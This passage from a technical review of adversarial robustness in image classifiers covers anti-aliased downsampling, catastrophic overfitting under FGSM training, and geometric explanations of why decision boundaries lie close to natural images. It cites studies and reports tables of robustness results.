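A more direct test is to make aliasing impossible at the downsampling step. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, replaced the usual sampling of every second value with a calculation in the frequency domain, FLC pooling for short:

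1. Take the Fourier transform of the feature map.
2. Keep only the frequencies below the Nyquist limit of the smaller grid. When the network halves the resolution, this leaves half of the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of all the coefficients.
3. Transform these back into a feature map, which is now half as wide and half as high.

FLC pooling turns the grey row with the ripple into a uniform 100, as averaging neighbours does. But it also completely removes a wave at 3/8 of a cycle per pixel, which averaging would only weaken, and it leaves a wave at 1/8 of a cycle per pixel at full strength.

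Earlier anti-aliasing methods blurred the feature map before sampling. The best known, BlurPool, uses an approximately Gaussian kernel. A Gaussian's frequency response falls towards zero but never reaches it, so some aliasing remains. A perfect cut-off would require an infinitely wide blurring kernel, so Grabinski and colleagues work on the whole Fourier transform instead. Their method has no settings to tune. It lengthened an epoch of FGSM training from 27 to 35 seconds, while an epoch of PGD training took 115 seconds. However, it does nothing about the frequencies that the ReLU creates.

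We can check that the method has an effect without attacking the network. Aliasing makes a network sensitive to small shifts, because moving an image by one pixel changes which values the sampling keeps. Grabinski and colleagues shifted test images and counted how often ordinarily trained networks kept their answer. The standard PreAct-ResNet-18 did so for 86.48% of images and the version with FLC pooling for 94.46%. BlurPool scored 86.19%, no better than the standard network, perhaps because it was designed for images larger than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 pixels. Adaptive BlurPool, a later version that learns its blurring filters, reached 91.47%.

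### Little gain under ordinary training

These networks were much steadier under shifts but hardly more robust to attack. Grabinski and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, FLC pooling raised accuracy under PGD from 7.15% to 10.00% at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from 6.68% to 11.27%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 95.08% to 94.66%.

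They call these gains marginal and conclude that removing aliasing alone doesn't make a network robust. They attribute the remaining weakness to the very high dimension of the space in which networks make their decisions. FLC pooling had a clear effect on shifts, so a faulty filter doesn't explain the small gain. In this network, aliasing at the downsampling layers accounts for at most a small part of the vulnerability.

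### A large gain under FGSM training

The results were different when Grabinski and colleagues combined the same pooling with FGSM training at 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that perturbation size. Wavelet pooling, another anti-aliasing method, keeps the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform.

| Downsampling | PreAct-ResNet-18, FGSM | PreAct-ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
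|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.37% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Standard, stopped early | 61.71% | 3.76% | 28.54% |
| BlurPool | 78.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive BlurPool | 77.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 64.16% | 5.92% | 0.00% |
| FLC pooling | 58.25% | 36.69% | 38.37% |

FLC pooling has the lowest score in the FGSM column but by far the highest under AutoAttack. The standard network classifies FGSM images almost as well as unaltered ones (90.37% against 90.81%), yet AutoAttack fools it every time. It has learned to resist the one-step attack but still has adversarial examples, which is a form of gradient masking. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the FLC network's score, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. The FLC network also correctly classified 83.64% of the images perturbed to fool the standard network.

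Most of the rise from 0.00% to 36.69% comes from comparing a training run that collapsed with one that didn't, so it doesn't measure how much vulnerability aliasing causes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FGSM training did not collapse with standard downsampling, and FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.13% to 15.40%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network with FLC pooling had a robust accuracy of 27.29% at 4/255, against 26.24% for an earlier FGSM-trained network with standard downsampling. The network with FLC pooling was also about eight points more accurate on unaltered images. PGD-trained networks with standard downsampling did better, with robust accuracy of up to 34.96%.

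Grabinski's later runs support this reading. FGSM training with standard downsampling, stopped at the right time, reached 39.76% and 52.43% under PGD, compared with 38.41% for the FLC network. The experiments used different training schedules and attack settings, so the exact ranking means little, but a network whose downsampling causes aliasing can evidently be about as robust as one whose downsampling doesn't.

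Grabinski and colleagues suspect that FLC pooling prevents the collapse because networks that overfit to high frequencies tend to lose their robustness, and alias-free sampling keeps those frequencies from appearing as coarse structure. Adaptive BlurPool made networks steadier under shifts, so it removed some aliasing, but networks that used it still collapsed completely under FGSM training. Perhaps removing some of the aliasing gave no partial protection because the collapse is sudden, and a network either undergoes it or avoids it.

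One of their side experiments fits poorly with the explanation that folded frequencies trigger the collapse. They took the high frequencies that FLC pooling discards, sampled every second value, and added the result, which consists entirely of folded frequencies, back to the clean map. Sampling is linear, so with equal weights the two maps add up to what plain sampling produces. If the explanation were right, the collapse should have returned. Instead, accuracy under PGD was 38.02%, almost the same as the 38.41% without the addition. In a second variant, they added the ordinary downsampled map and got 38.30%.

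These results don't rule out aliasing as the trigger. The networks may have learned to keep high frequencies weak before the sampling step. The outcome may also be due to chance, since Grabinski and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. They discuss the experiment only as a check on whether FLC pooling discards too much useful detail, but it also bears on the cause, because it suggests that a network can retain folded frequencies without collapsing.

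Other evidence also suggests that downsampling isn't the only cause of catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), cited by Grabinski and colleagues, found it even in networks with a single convolutional layer. They countered it with a penalty called GradAlign, which is meant to flatten the loss around each image and leaves the downsampling unchanged. FLC pooling is therefore one of several ways to stabilise FGSM training.

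### Filtering the whole network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba got a much larger effect without adversarial training. They filtered the downsampling layers, max-pooling and ReLUs of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and trained it normally on CIFAR-10. They then attacked it with 20-step PGD. Their tables don't give a unit for attack strength, but for L∞ it is presumably 1/255.

| L∞ strength | Standard | One blur at the input | Fully anti-aliased | PGD-trained |
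|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.63% | 90.80% | 87.44% | 83.58% |
| 2 | 11.73% | 29.66% | 61.67% | 74.66% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 3.97% | 25.71% | 63.85% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 5.65% | 42.08% |

Full anti-aliasing raised accuracy by 50 percentage points at strength 2, but accuracy was only 5.65% at strength 8, the usual attack strength. So for more than half of the test images, PGD found no adversarial example at strength 2 but did find one at strength 8. Anti-aliasing appears to have moved the decision boundary a few brightness levels further from these images, which still leaves it within reach of an attack of the usual strength.

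This is still far more than FLC pooling gained under ordinary training, which was less than three points at 1/255. The difference is partly because Grabinski and colleagues altered only the few steps that reduce the resolution, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also enlarged, blurred and shrank the feature map around every ReLU, and a ResNet-50 has dozens of those. The repeated filtering lowered accuracy on unaltered images by over six points, and by 18 points on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64 pixel photographs.

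They also changed the ReLU itself. Since an attacker can supply feature maps that consist mostly of high frequencies, they wanted to limit how much any ReLU can alter its input. For a channel with values $Z$, their quantile ReLU computes

$$\mathrm{QReLU}_q(Z) = \max\big(Z + \max(-Z_q, 0),\; 0\big),$$

where $Z_q$ is the $q$-th quantile of the channel and $q = 0.4$. Suppose that 40% of the values in a channel lie below −3. The function first adds 3 to every value and then replaces the remaining negative values with zero. A value of −1, which an ordinary ReLU would erase, becomes 2. At least 60% of the values therefore survive, apart from a shift that is the same for the whole channel.

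Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested blurring and the quantile ReLU separately at strength 2. In the ResNet-50, blurring alone did much worse than the combination, and the quantile ReLU alone helped little. In VGG-11, a simpler network without shortcuts, blurring alone did about as well as both together. The ResNet-50 result partly reconciles the two groups' findings, since the PreAct-ResNet-18 with FLC pooling was also a residual network protected only by filtering.

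Some of the 50-point gain may have little to do with aliasing, though. The quantile ReLU lets at least 60% of its values through unchanged, so it is closer to a linear function than a layer that sets about half of them to zero, and this could itself affect robustness. A blur also weakens a perturbation's high frequencies, whether or not they would have aliased later. In the table, a single blur at the input raised accuracy at strength 2 from 11.73% to 29.66% without changing any of the network's layers.

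Another reason for caution is that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack. Gradient masking is still possible, although they argue that it is not a concern because their changes are differentiable and behave the same way in training and testing. Multiplying the logits by a constant, as in Croce and Hein's example, is differentiable and can still leave PGD with a gradient of zero. The standard ResNet-50 also kept 11.73% accuracy at attack strength 2, whereas the standard PreAct-ResNet-18 of Grabinski and colleagues kept only 7.15% at half that strength, if the units are the same. Either the ResNet-50 was more robust or the attacks on it were less effective.

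Their one-step results certainly overstate how robust anti-aliasing makes a network. Against an L2 version of FGSM, anti-aliasing alone beat adversarial training at every strength on CIFAR-10, for both ResNet-50 and VGG-11. On TinyImageNet it did so only at strength 8. The anti-aliased ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept 64.46% accuracy against this attack at strength 8. Against the L2 version of PGD, which takes multiple steps, it kept 14.43%, while the adversarially trained network kept 22.28%.

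Filtering two or three of the network's five blocks gave close to the full benefit in almost every case. This agrees with Grabinski's observation that robust and ordinary networks differ in aliasing mainly in their early layers. For their last experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore filtered only the first two blocks and added adversarial training with PGD under an L∞ budget. Compared with adversarial training alone, this improved accuracy under L2 attacks but reduced it under L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 at strength 8, accuracy rose from 22.28% to 38.29% under L2 attacks and fell from 42.08% to 39.50% under L∞ attacks. On TinyImageNet, it rose from 26.29% to 47.10% under L2 attacks and fell from 18.75% to 15.48% under L∞ attacks.

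If the filters work by removing aliasing, we would expect larger gains under L2 attacks, because aliasing is more useful to an L2 attacker than to an L∞ attacker. Not every result fits this pattern. With FLC pooling and FGSM training on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by about four points under L∞ attacks and by less than one point under L2 attacks.

### Ringing, transformers and lost detail

FLC pooling introduces faint echoes around every edge, because cutting off a spectrum sharply is the same as filtering the image with the function $\sin(x)/x$, whose ripples fade slowly. When Grabinski repeatedly downsampled a photograph of a zebra with FLC pooling, echoes appeared around the animal's head. Her improved method, aliasing and sinc artifact-free pooling (ASAP), multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window before the cut. The window is a smooth curve that peaks at frequency zero and falls towards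 the high frequencies, which makes the cut less abrupt and reduces the echoes.

In her 2025 dissertation, Grabinski reports that networks with ASAP are more robust than networks with standard downsampling, both with and without adversarial training, and that ASAP lowers the risk of catastrophic overfitting. She concludes that alias-free downsampling improves a network's native robustness, which sounds more confident than the 2022 conclusion that removing aliasing alone isn't enough. For FLC pooling on CIFAR-10, the evidence for native robustness is the small gain described above. FLC pooling already removes all the aliasing at the sampling step, so any advantage ASAP has over it must come from something else, such as the weaker echoes or the extra damping of high frequencies.

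Aliasing can also occur in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, because some of them reduce the image's resolution in stages. In *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel. They found that accuracy was lower for images with a larger share of feature-map power above the Nyquist limit of the next grid. This held for a ResNet-50, the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

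That comparison used images that hadn't been attacked, so it concerns ordinary mistakes. It is also a correlation across images, and finely detailed images may be harder to label for reasons unrelated to sampling. Still, it shows that transformers produce feature maps containing frequencies that the next sampling step can't represent.

Chen and colleagues object to low-pass filters because the filters destroy detail that a network needs. They instead stretch the detailed parts of a feature map before downsampling and reverse the distortion later. Sampling a region twice as densely halves its frequencies, which can bring them below the limit. This improved a segmentation network built on the Swin Transformer by 1.5 points on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. They also report better robustness to adversarial attacks. Their objection fits the results of Rodríguez-Muñoz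 and Torralba, whose most heavily filtered networks lost the most accuracy on unaltered images.

### Which frequencies attackers use

If attacks depended mainly on aliasing, their perturbations should consist mostly of high frequencies. Early work assumed that they do, but later measurements contradict this. Grabinski cites a 2023 study by Hossain and colleagues, which found that the frequencies depend strongly on the dataset and differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In her own measurements on CIFAR-10, the frequencies also depended on the network and its training.

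The frequencies of adversarial perturbations can change abruptly during training. Grabinski attacked the same PreAct-ResNet-18 in successive epochs of FGSM training. In epochs 179 and 180, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, like those against other robust networks. In epochs 181 and 182, after the collapse, most of their energy was at high frequencies. Of the networks compared, the collapsed ones fit the aliasing account best, because their aliasing rises just as the perturbations shift to the high frequencies that alias.

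An attacker uses the gradient to find changes the network responds to, so the frequencies in a perturbation show where that network is sensitive. Grabinski describes 2019 experiments in which Yin and colleagues trained networks on altered images, which made them less sensitive to high-frequency noise but more sensitive to low-frequency changes. Anti-aliasing seems to shift the weakness in a similar way. When Grabinski and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their FGSM-trained networks, the perturbations against standard downsampling had a fine, high-frequency structure, while those against FLC pooling altered the broad structure of the image. More than half of the images still had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size.

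## Why does a decision boundary lie so close to ordinary images?

Networks whose downsampling layers cannot alias still have adversarial examples, and so does logistic regression, which has no downsampling layers. An older group of explanations starts from the fact that these classifiers all take inputs of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a decision boundary can lie very close to an image in one direction and far away in almost every other.

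### The margin of a linear classifier

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

and it chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With more than two classes, $f$ is the difference between two logits, and each pair of classes has a flat boundary of its own.

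Suppose that $f(x)$ is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -f(x)$. Among all perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points directly against $w$ lowers the score the most, by $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack is the FGSM step, which here moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Setting each reduction equal to the score gives the two margins:

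$$r_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose all $d$ weights have the same size $m$. The worst-case L∞ perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon m d$. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts ε at random, most of the contributions cancel. The change is then zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$, so the worst case is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective as a typical random perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor for random noise near a flat boundary. It is about 55 for CIFAR-10. With $m = 1$ and ε = 8/255, the worst-case perturbation changes the score by 96 and a typical random one by about 1.7, although both move every pixel value by eight levels.

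In general, the factor is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is largest when the weights are equal. It is about 44 for CIFAR-10 if the weights follow a normal distribution, and 1 if the classifier uses only one pixel value.

### The linear explanation and the scaling objection

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one level, so a classifier should ignore changes of that size too. But the worst-case change in the score, $\varepsilon m d$, grows with the number of inputs while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so many individually negligible changes can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components, such as the ReLU, to make training easier.

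The cancellation also explains why random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with ε randomly added or subtracted at each pixel. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the score also grows with dimension. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, $w \cdot x$ grows in proportion to $d$, just as the worst-case change does. Their ratio stays constant, and so does the L∞ margin.

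One experiment tested whether images with more pixels are easier to attack by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The attacks were therefore just as visible on the large images, even though these had 51 times as many pixels.

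The strength of the objection depends on what the extra inputs contribute to the score. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats existing pixels, so their contributions add up. If the extra inputs had little to do with the class, their contributions would partly cancel, and the score might grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The worst-case change would still grow in proportion to $d$, so the L∞ margin would shrink. Adding inputs can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

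The objection doesn't affect the gap between random and worst-case perturbations, because the factor $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ doesn't involve the score. But a second example from Tanay and Griffin shows that a large gap doesn't imply a small margin. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight all 5,000 pixels on the right equally. An attacker with an L∞ budget has to move every one of those pixels by 0.5, halfway from black to white, to reach the boundary, and a person would also call the resulting grey image a borderline case. With random signs, changes of 0.5 would typically cover only about a seventieth of that distance. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples at any small budget, even though it is linear, has 10,000 inputs and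 is far more sensitive to worst-case changes than to random ones.

### What errors in noise imply

Image classifiers also make mistakes on pictures with visible random noise added. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we can predict roughly where the decision boundary lies from these mistakes alone.

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. With a flat boundary, the noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The label changes when that amount is below $-f(x)$, so the error rate is

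$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{r_2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r_2 = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

For example, suppose σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is about 5.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a perturbation less than one twentieth as long as the noise. With only three inputs, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary.

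Under the formula, the margin also grows slowly as the error rate falls. To increase the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.5, a common L2 budget for CIFAR-10, the classifier would have to cut its error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes their boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its boundaries were further away than the formula predicts.

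The formula is less reliable for a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, a network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur. An estimate based on one kind of error can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another class.

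Accuracy in noise and robustness to attack do not always improve together. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially became more robust to small perturbations without getting better at classifying noisy digits. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Where accuracy in noise does track distance to the decision boundary, it provides a test for gradient masking that doesn't use gradients. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in noise for several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None of the defences improved it, whereas moving a flat boundary farther from the images would have.

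### Concentration of measure

Another group of arguments replaces the noise formula's assumption about the boundary with assumptions about the data. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional shapes to have nearly all their volume or surface close to any boundary that cuts off a substantial part of them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point comes from. Their theorem has three premises:

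1. The points of a class are spread evenly over the surface of the sphere.
2. The classifier mislabels some fraction $\mu$ of that surface.
3. The number of dimensions is large.

The proof asks how a classifier could arrange its errors so that they are as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. On a unit sphere with many dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore has to begin only $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ above it. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

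$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this limit is about 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. The limit applies to any classifier with that error rate.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD, keeping each perturbed point on its sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in ten million, the theorem would allow an average distance of at most about 0.23. Three architectures, trained on varying amounts of data, all came close to the theoretical limit. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors late in training.

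A similar argument applies to a cube. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2018 result by Shafahi and colleagues, who considered images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. If each class takes up a large enough share of the cube, any classifier has adversarial examples that change on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ pixels. The square root also appears in a simple example where pictures have 3,072 values, each randomly 0 or 1, and a classifier checks whether more than half of them are 1. The number of ones has a standard deviation of half the square root of 3,072, or about 28, so for half of all pictures, an attacker can change the label by flipping 19 values or fewer.

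### Do real images meet the premises?

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and images vary far more in some directions than in others. To test whether this matters, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which digits vary most. The average L2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with about as many errors to have boundaries five times further away. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that adversarial training has increased robustness on MNIST without reducing ordinary test error, which would be impossible if networks were already as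 robust as their error rates allowed.

Shamir and colleagues question whether the classes are large in the required sense. A network assigns a label to every possible input, including meaningless static, and natural cats may be a tiny fraction of everything it would label "cat". If they sat in the middle of that region, most of the region could lie near a boundary while every natural cat was far from one. Natural images aren't typical points of the region, so showing that a typical point is near the boundary doesn't show that natural images are.

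They also object that the theorems predict less than attackers achieve. A point near the edge of its region probably has only one other region next to it, so concentration of measure explains attacks that aim for any wrong label, but not how easily attackers can choose a particular one. The guarantee for the cube is also weak. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, while Shamir and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a single pixel altered a network's answer for most test images.

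"A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance" argues that an attacker who can change slightly more than ten inputs can set all ten scores of a ten-class network at will. In its MNIST experiments, changing certain sets of 11 pixels made the network classify a digit as any other digit. The argument limits the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change, which may even go outside the range of valid pixel values, so it doesn't explain small L2 or L∞ perturbations.

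The premise about the data certainly holds in one case, Gaussian noise around an image, because the researcher creates the distribution and it is spread exactly as the corresponding theorem requires. Ford and colleagues used this case to prove that if a classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ (below one half) of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the boundary. Five networks they tested were already close to this limit. The result concerns noisy copies, so the original image could still be further from the boundary.

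### Random and adversarial perturbations compared

Near a locally flat boundary in high dimensions, random noise rarely changes the label even when it is several times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* that the chance of such a change shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the L2 distance to the boundary, a standard upper bound on this chance is $e^{-d/(2k^2)}$. For CIFAR-10 ($d = 3072$) and $k = 5$, the bound is about $e^{-61}$.

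They tested the gap on pairs of classes, with a separate network for each pair. For every image they could attack, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation they had found. The table gives median results on test images. The last three columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one random perturbation worked.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Attackable images | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
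|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

On ImageNet, where images have about 150,000 values, random perturbations ten times as long as adversarial ones worked on only 2.5% of attackable images with one standard network and 1.4% with another. As expected, random perturbations become less effective as the dimension rises.

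The CIFAR-10 figure for tenfold noise is nevertheless much higher than a flat boundary would give. With a flat boundary, each random perturbation would have about a one in 70 million chance of changing the label, so 2,000 attempts should almost never succeed. At least one attempt succeeded for two images in five. The boundary may curve, or the attack may not have found the shortest perturbation. The chance depends so strongly on distance that a boundary a little over a third closer than the attack suggested would explain the result.

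Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If the typical distance to the boundary approaches zero as the dimension grows, random noise keeps a fixed chance of changing the label, and the classifier would make obvious mistakes in ordinary use. A classifier for which this distance is small but does not approach zero can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

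The evidence on training with noise is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attack, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of attackable CIFAR-10 images and a large loss of accuracy. The two groups used different networks and measures, and a defence can increase the perturbation an attack needs without preventing the attack. Noise is also hard to learn from, as one of Ford's networks reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise.

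### The boundary in many directions

An attack usually finds one point on the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for many more around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to 50 directions. The table shows accuracy when the perturbation may use only the first or only the tenth of these directions.

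| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

For every image, a perturbation of length 0.5 in any one of the first ten directions was enough to cross a decision boundary of the ordinary network. The distance to the boundary kept growing slowly and smoothly in later directions, and at the 50th the perturbations against the ordinary network were still hard to see. This is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

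The search can reach 50 directions only if the boundaries are curved. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so every direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. A single flat boundary would therefore yield only one direction. With ten classes, an image has at most nine boundaries between its own class and another, so if all of them were flat, the search would run out after nine directions.

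The flat-boundary formula may predict errors in noise so well because the boundary is nearly flat in the directions that noise mostly covers and curves sharply only in those that attacks use. Paiton and colleagues found much more curvature within the directions chosen by their search than within randomly chosen ones. Random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so it has only a small component in the directions the search chose.

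In a comparison of two architectures and two kinds of training, adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from ordinary images and made it flatter. The boundary's distance and curvature depended far more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images.

### Following an attack step by step

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tracked how attacks approach the decision boundary in three versions of a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. One version had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per version and recorded the loss, the angle between successive gradients and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

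| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 0.1 | PGD accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two versions are about equally robust, so we'd expect them to be similar. Durgule emphasises that the curves were similar despite a difference of 60 percentage points in robustness, but that difference appears only at ε = 0.2, so the comparison doesn't show that loss is a poor guide to robustness.

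At the first step, successive gradients of the version trained at 0.1 pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.758 (1 would mean identical directions). For the version trained at 0.2, the average was only 0.198, so a model can score well under PGD without smooth, consistent gradients. But erratic gradients can also weaken the attack, and Durgule didn't run AutoAttack, so some of the advantage at 0.2 could be gradient masking.

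The accuracies also show that, for about 65% of the test images, the version trained at a budget of 0.1 withstood PGD at 0.1 but failed at 0.2. Training had moved the decision boundary past the perturbations it used, but not much further for most images.

### Does a nearby boundary explain anything?

By definition, an image has an adversarial example when the decision boundary is closer to it than the largest allowed perturbation, so saying that the boundary is close only restates the problem. An explanation must include an independent reason for the boundary's position.

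The same objection can be made to the argument from noise. For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise depends only on the ratio of the margin to the noise's standard deviation, σ, so measuring errors in noise is another way of measuring the margin. Ford and colleagues showed that adversarial examples require no unusual geometry beyond what the errors in noise already imply. Their result does not explain why networks make so many of those errors.

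The theorem about spheres derives a short distance from an error rate and the shape of the data, so it isn't circular. Gilmer and colleagues say it changes the question from why classifiers are vulnerable to why they make any errors at all. They studied that question with a simpler network whose boundary on the sphere task is always an ellipsoid. It can separate the spheres perfectly, and with unlimited training data it learned to do so and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid was misshapen along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples.

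In another run, they started the network with a perfect boundary and continued training. The average loss went down, yet after 1,000 steps PGD could find errors again. The dimension and the data stayed the same, so neither can explain why the boundary moved. Training was lowering the average loss, and a boundary that cuts slightly into a sphere adds almost nothing to that average if random points practically never land in the part it cuts off.

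On MNIST, the distance to the boundary depends even more on training. Besides the set of errors that was 6.59 away from digits on average, Gilmer and colleagues constructed one with a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction in which digits hardly vary. This set contained only 0.01% of the digits, compared with 1% for the other, but was on average only 0.084 away from them. A classifier could therefore make very few mistakes on ordinary digits and still have a boundary that close to nearly all of them. Tanay and Griffin's explanation, boundary tilting, is based on this possibility.

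## How does training place the boundary there?

Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts the boundary until it lies close to the data, with almost no effect on accuracy. Others attribute the boundary's position to how the loss function weights examples, or to the particular solution that gradient descent reaches when many would fit the data.

### Tilting a boundary at no cost in accuracy

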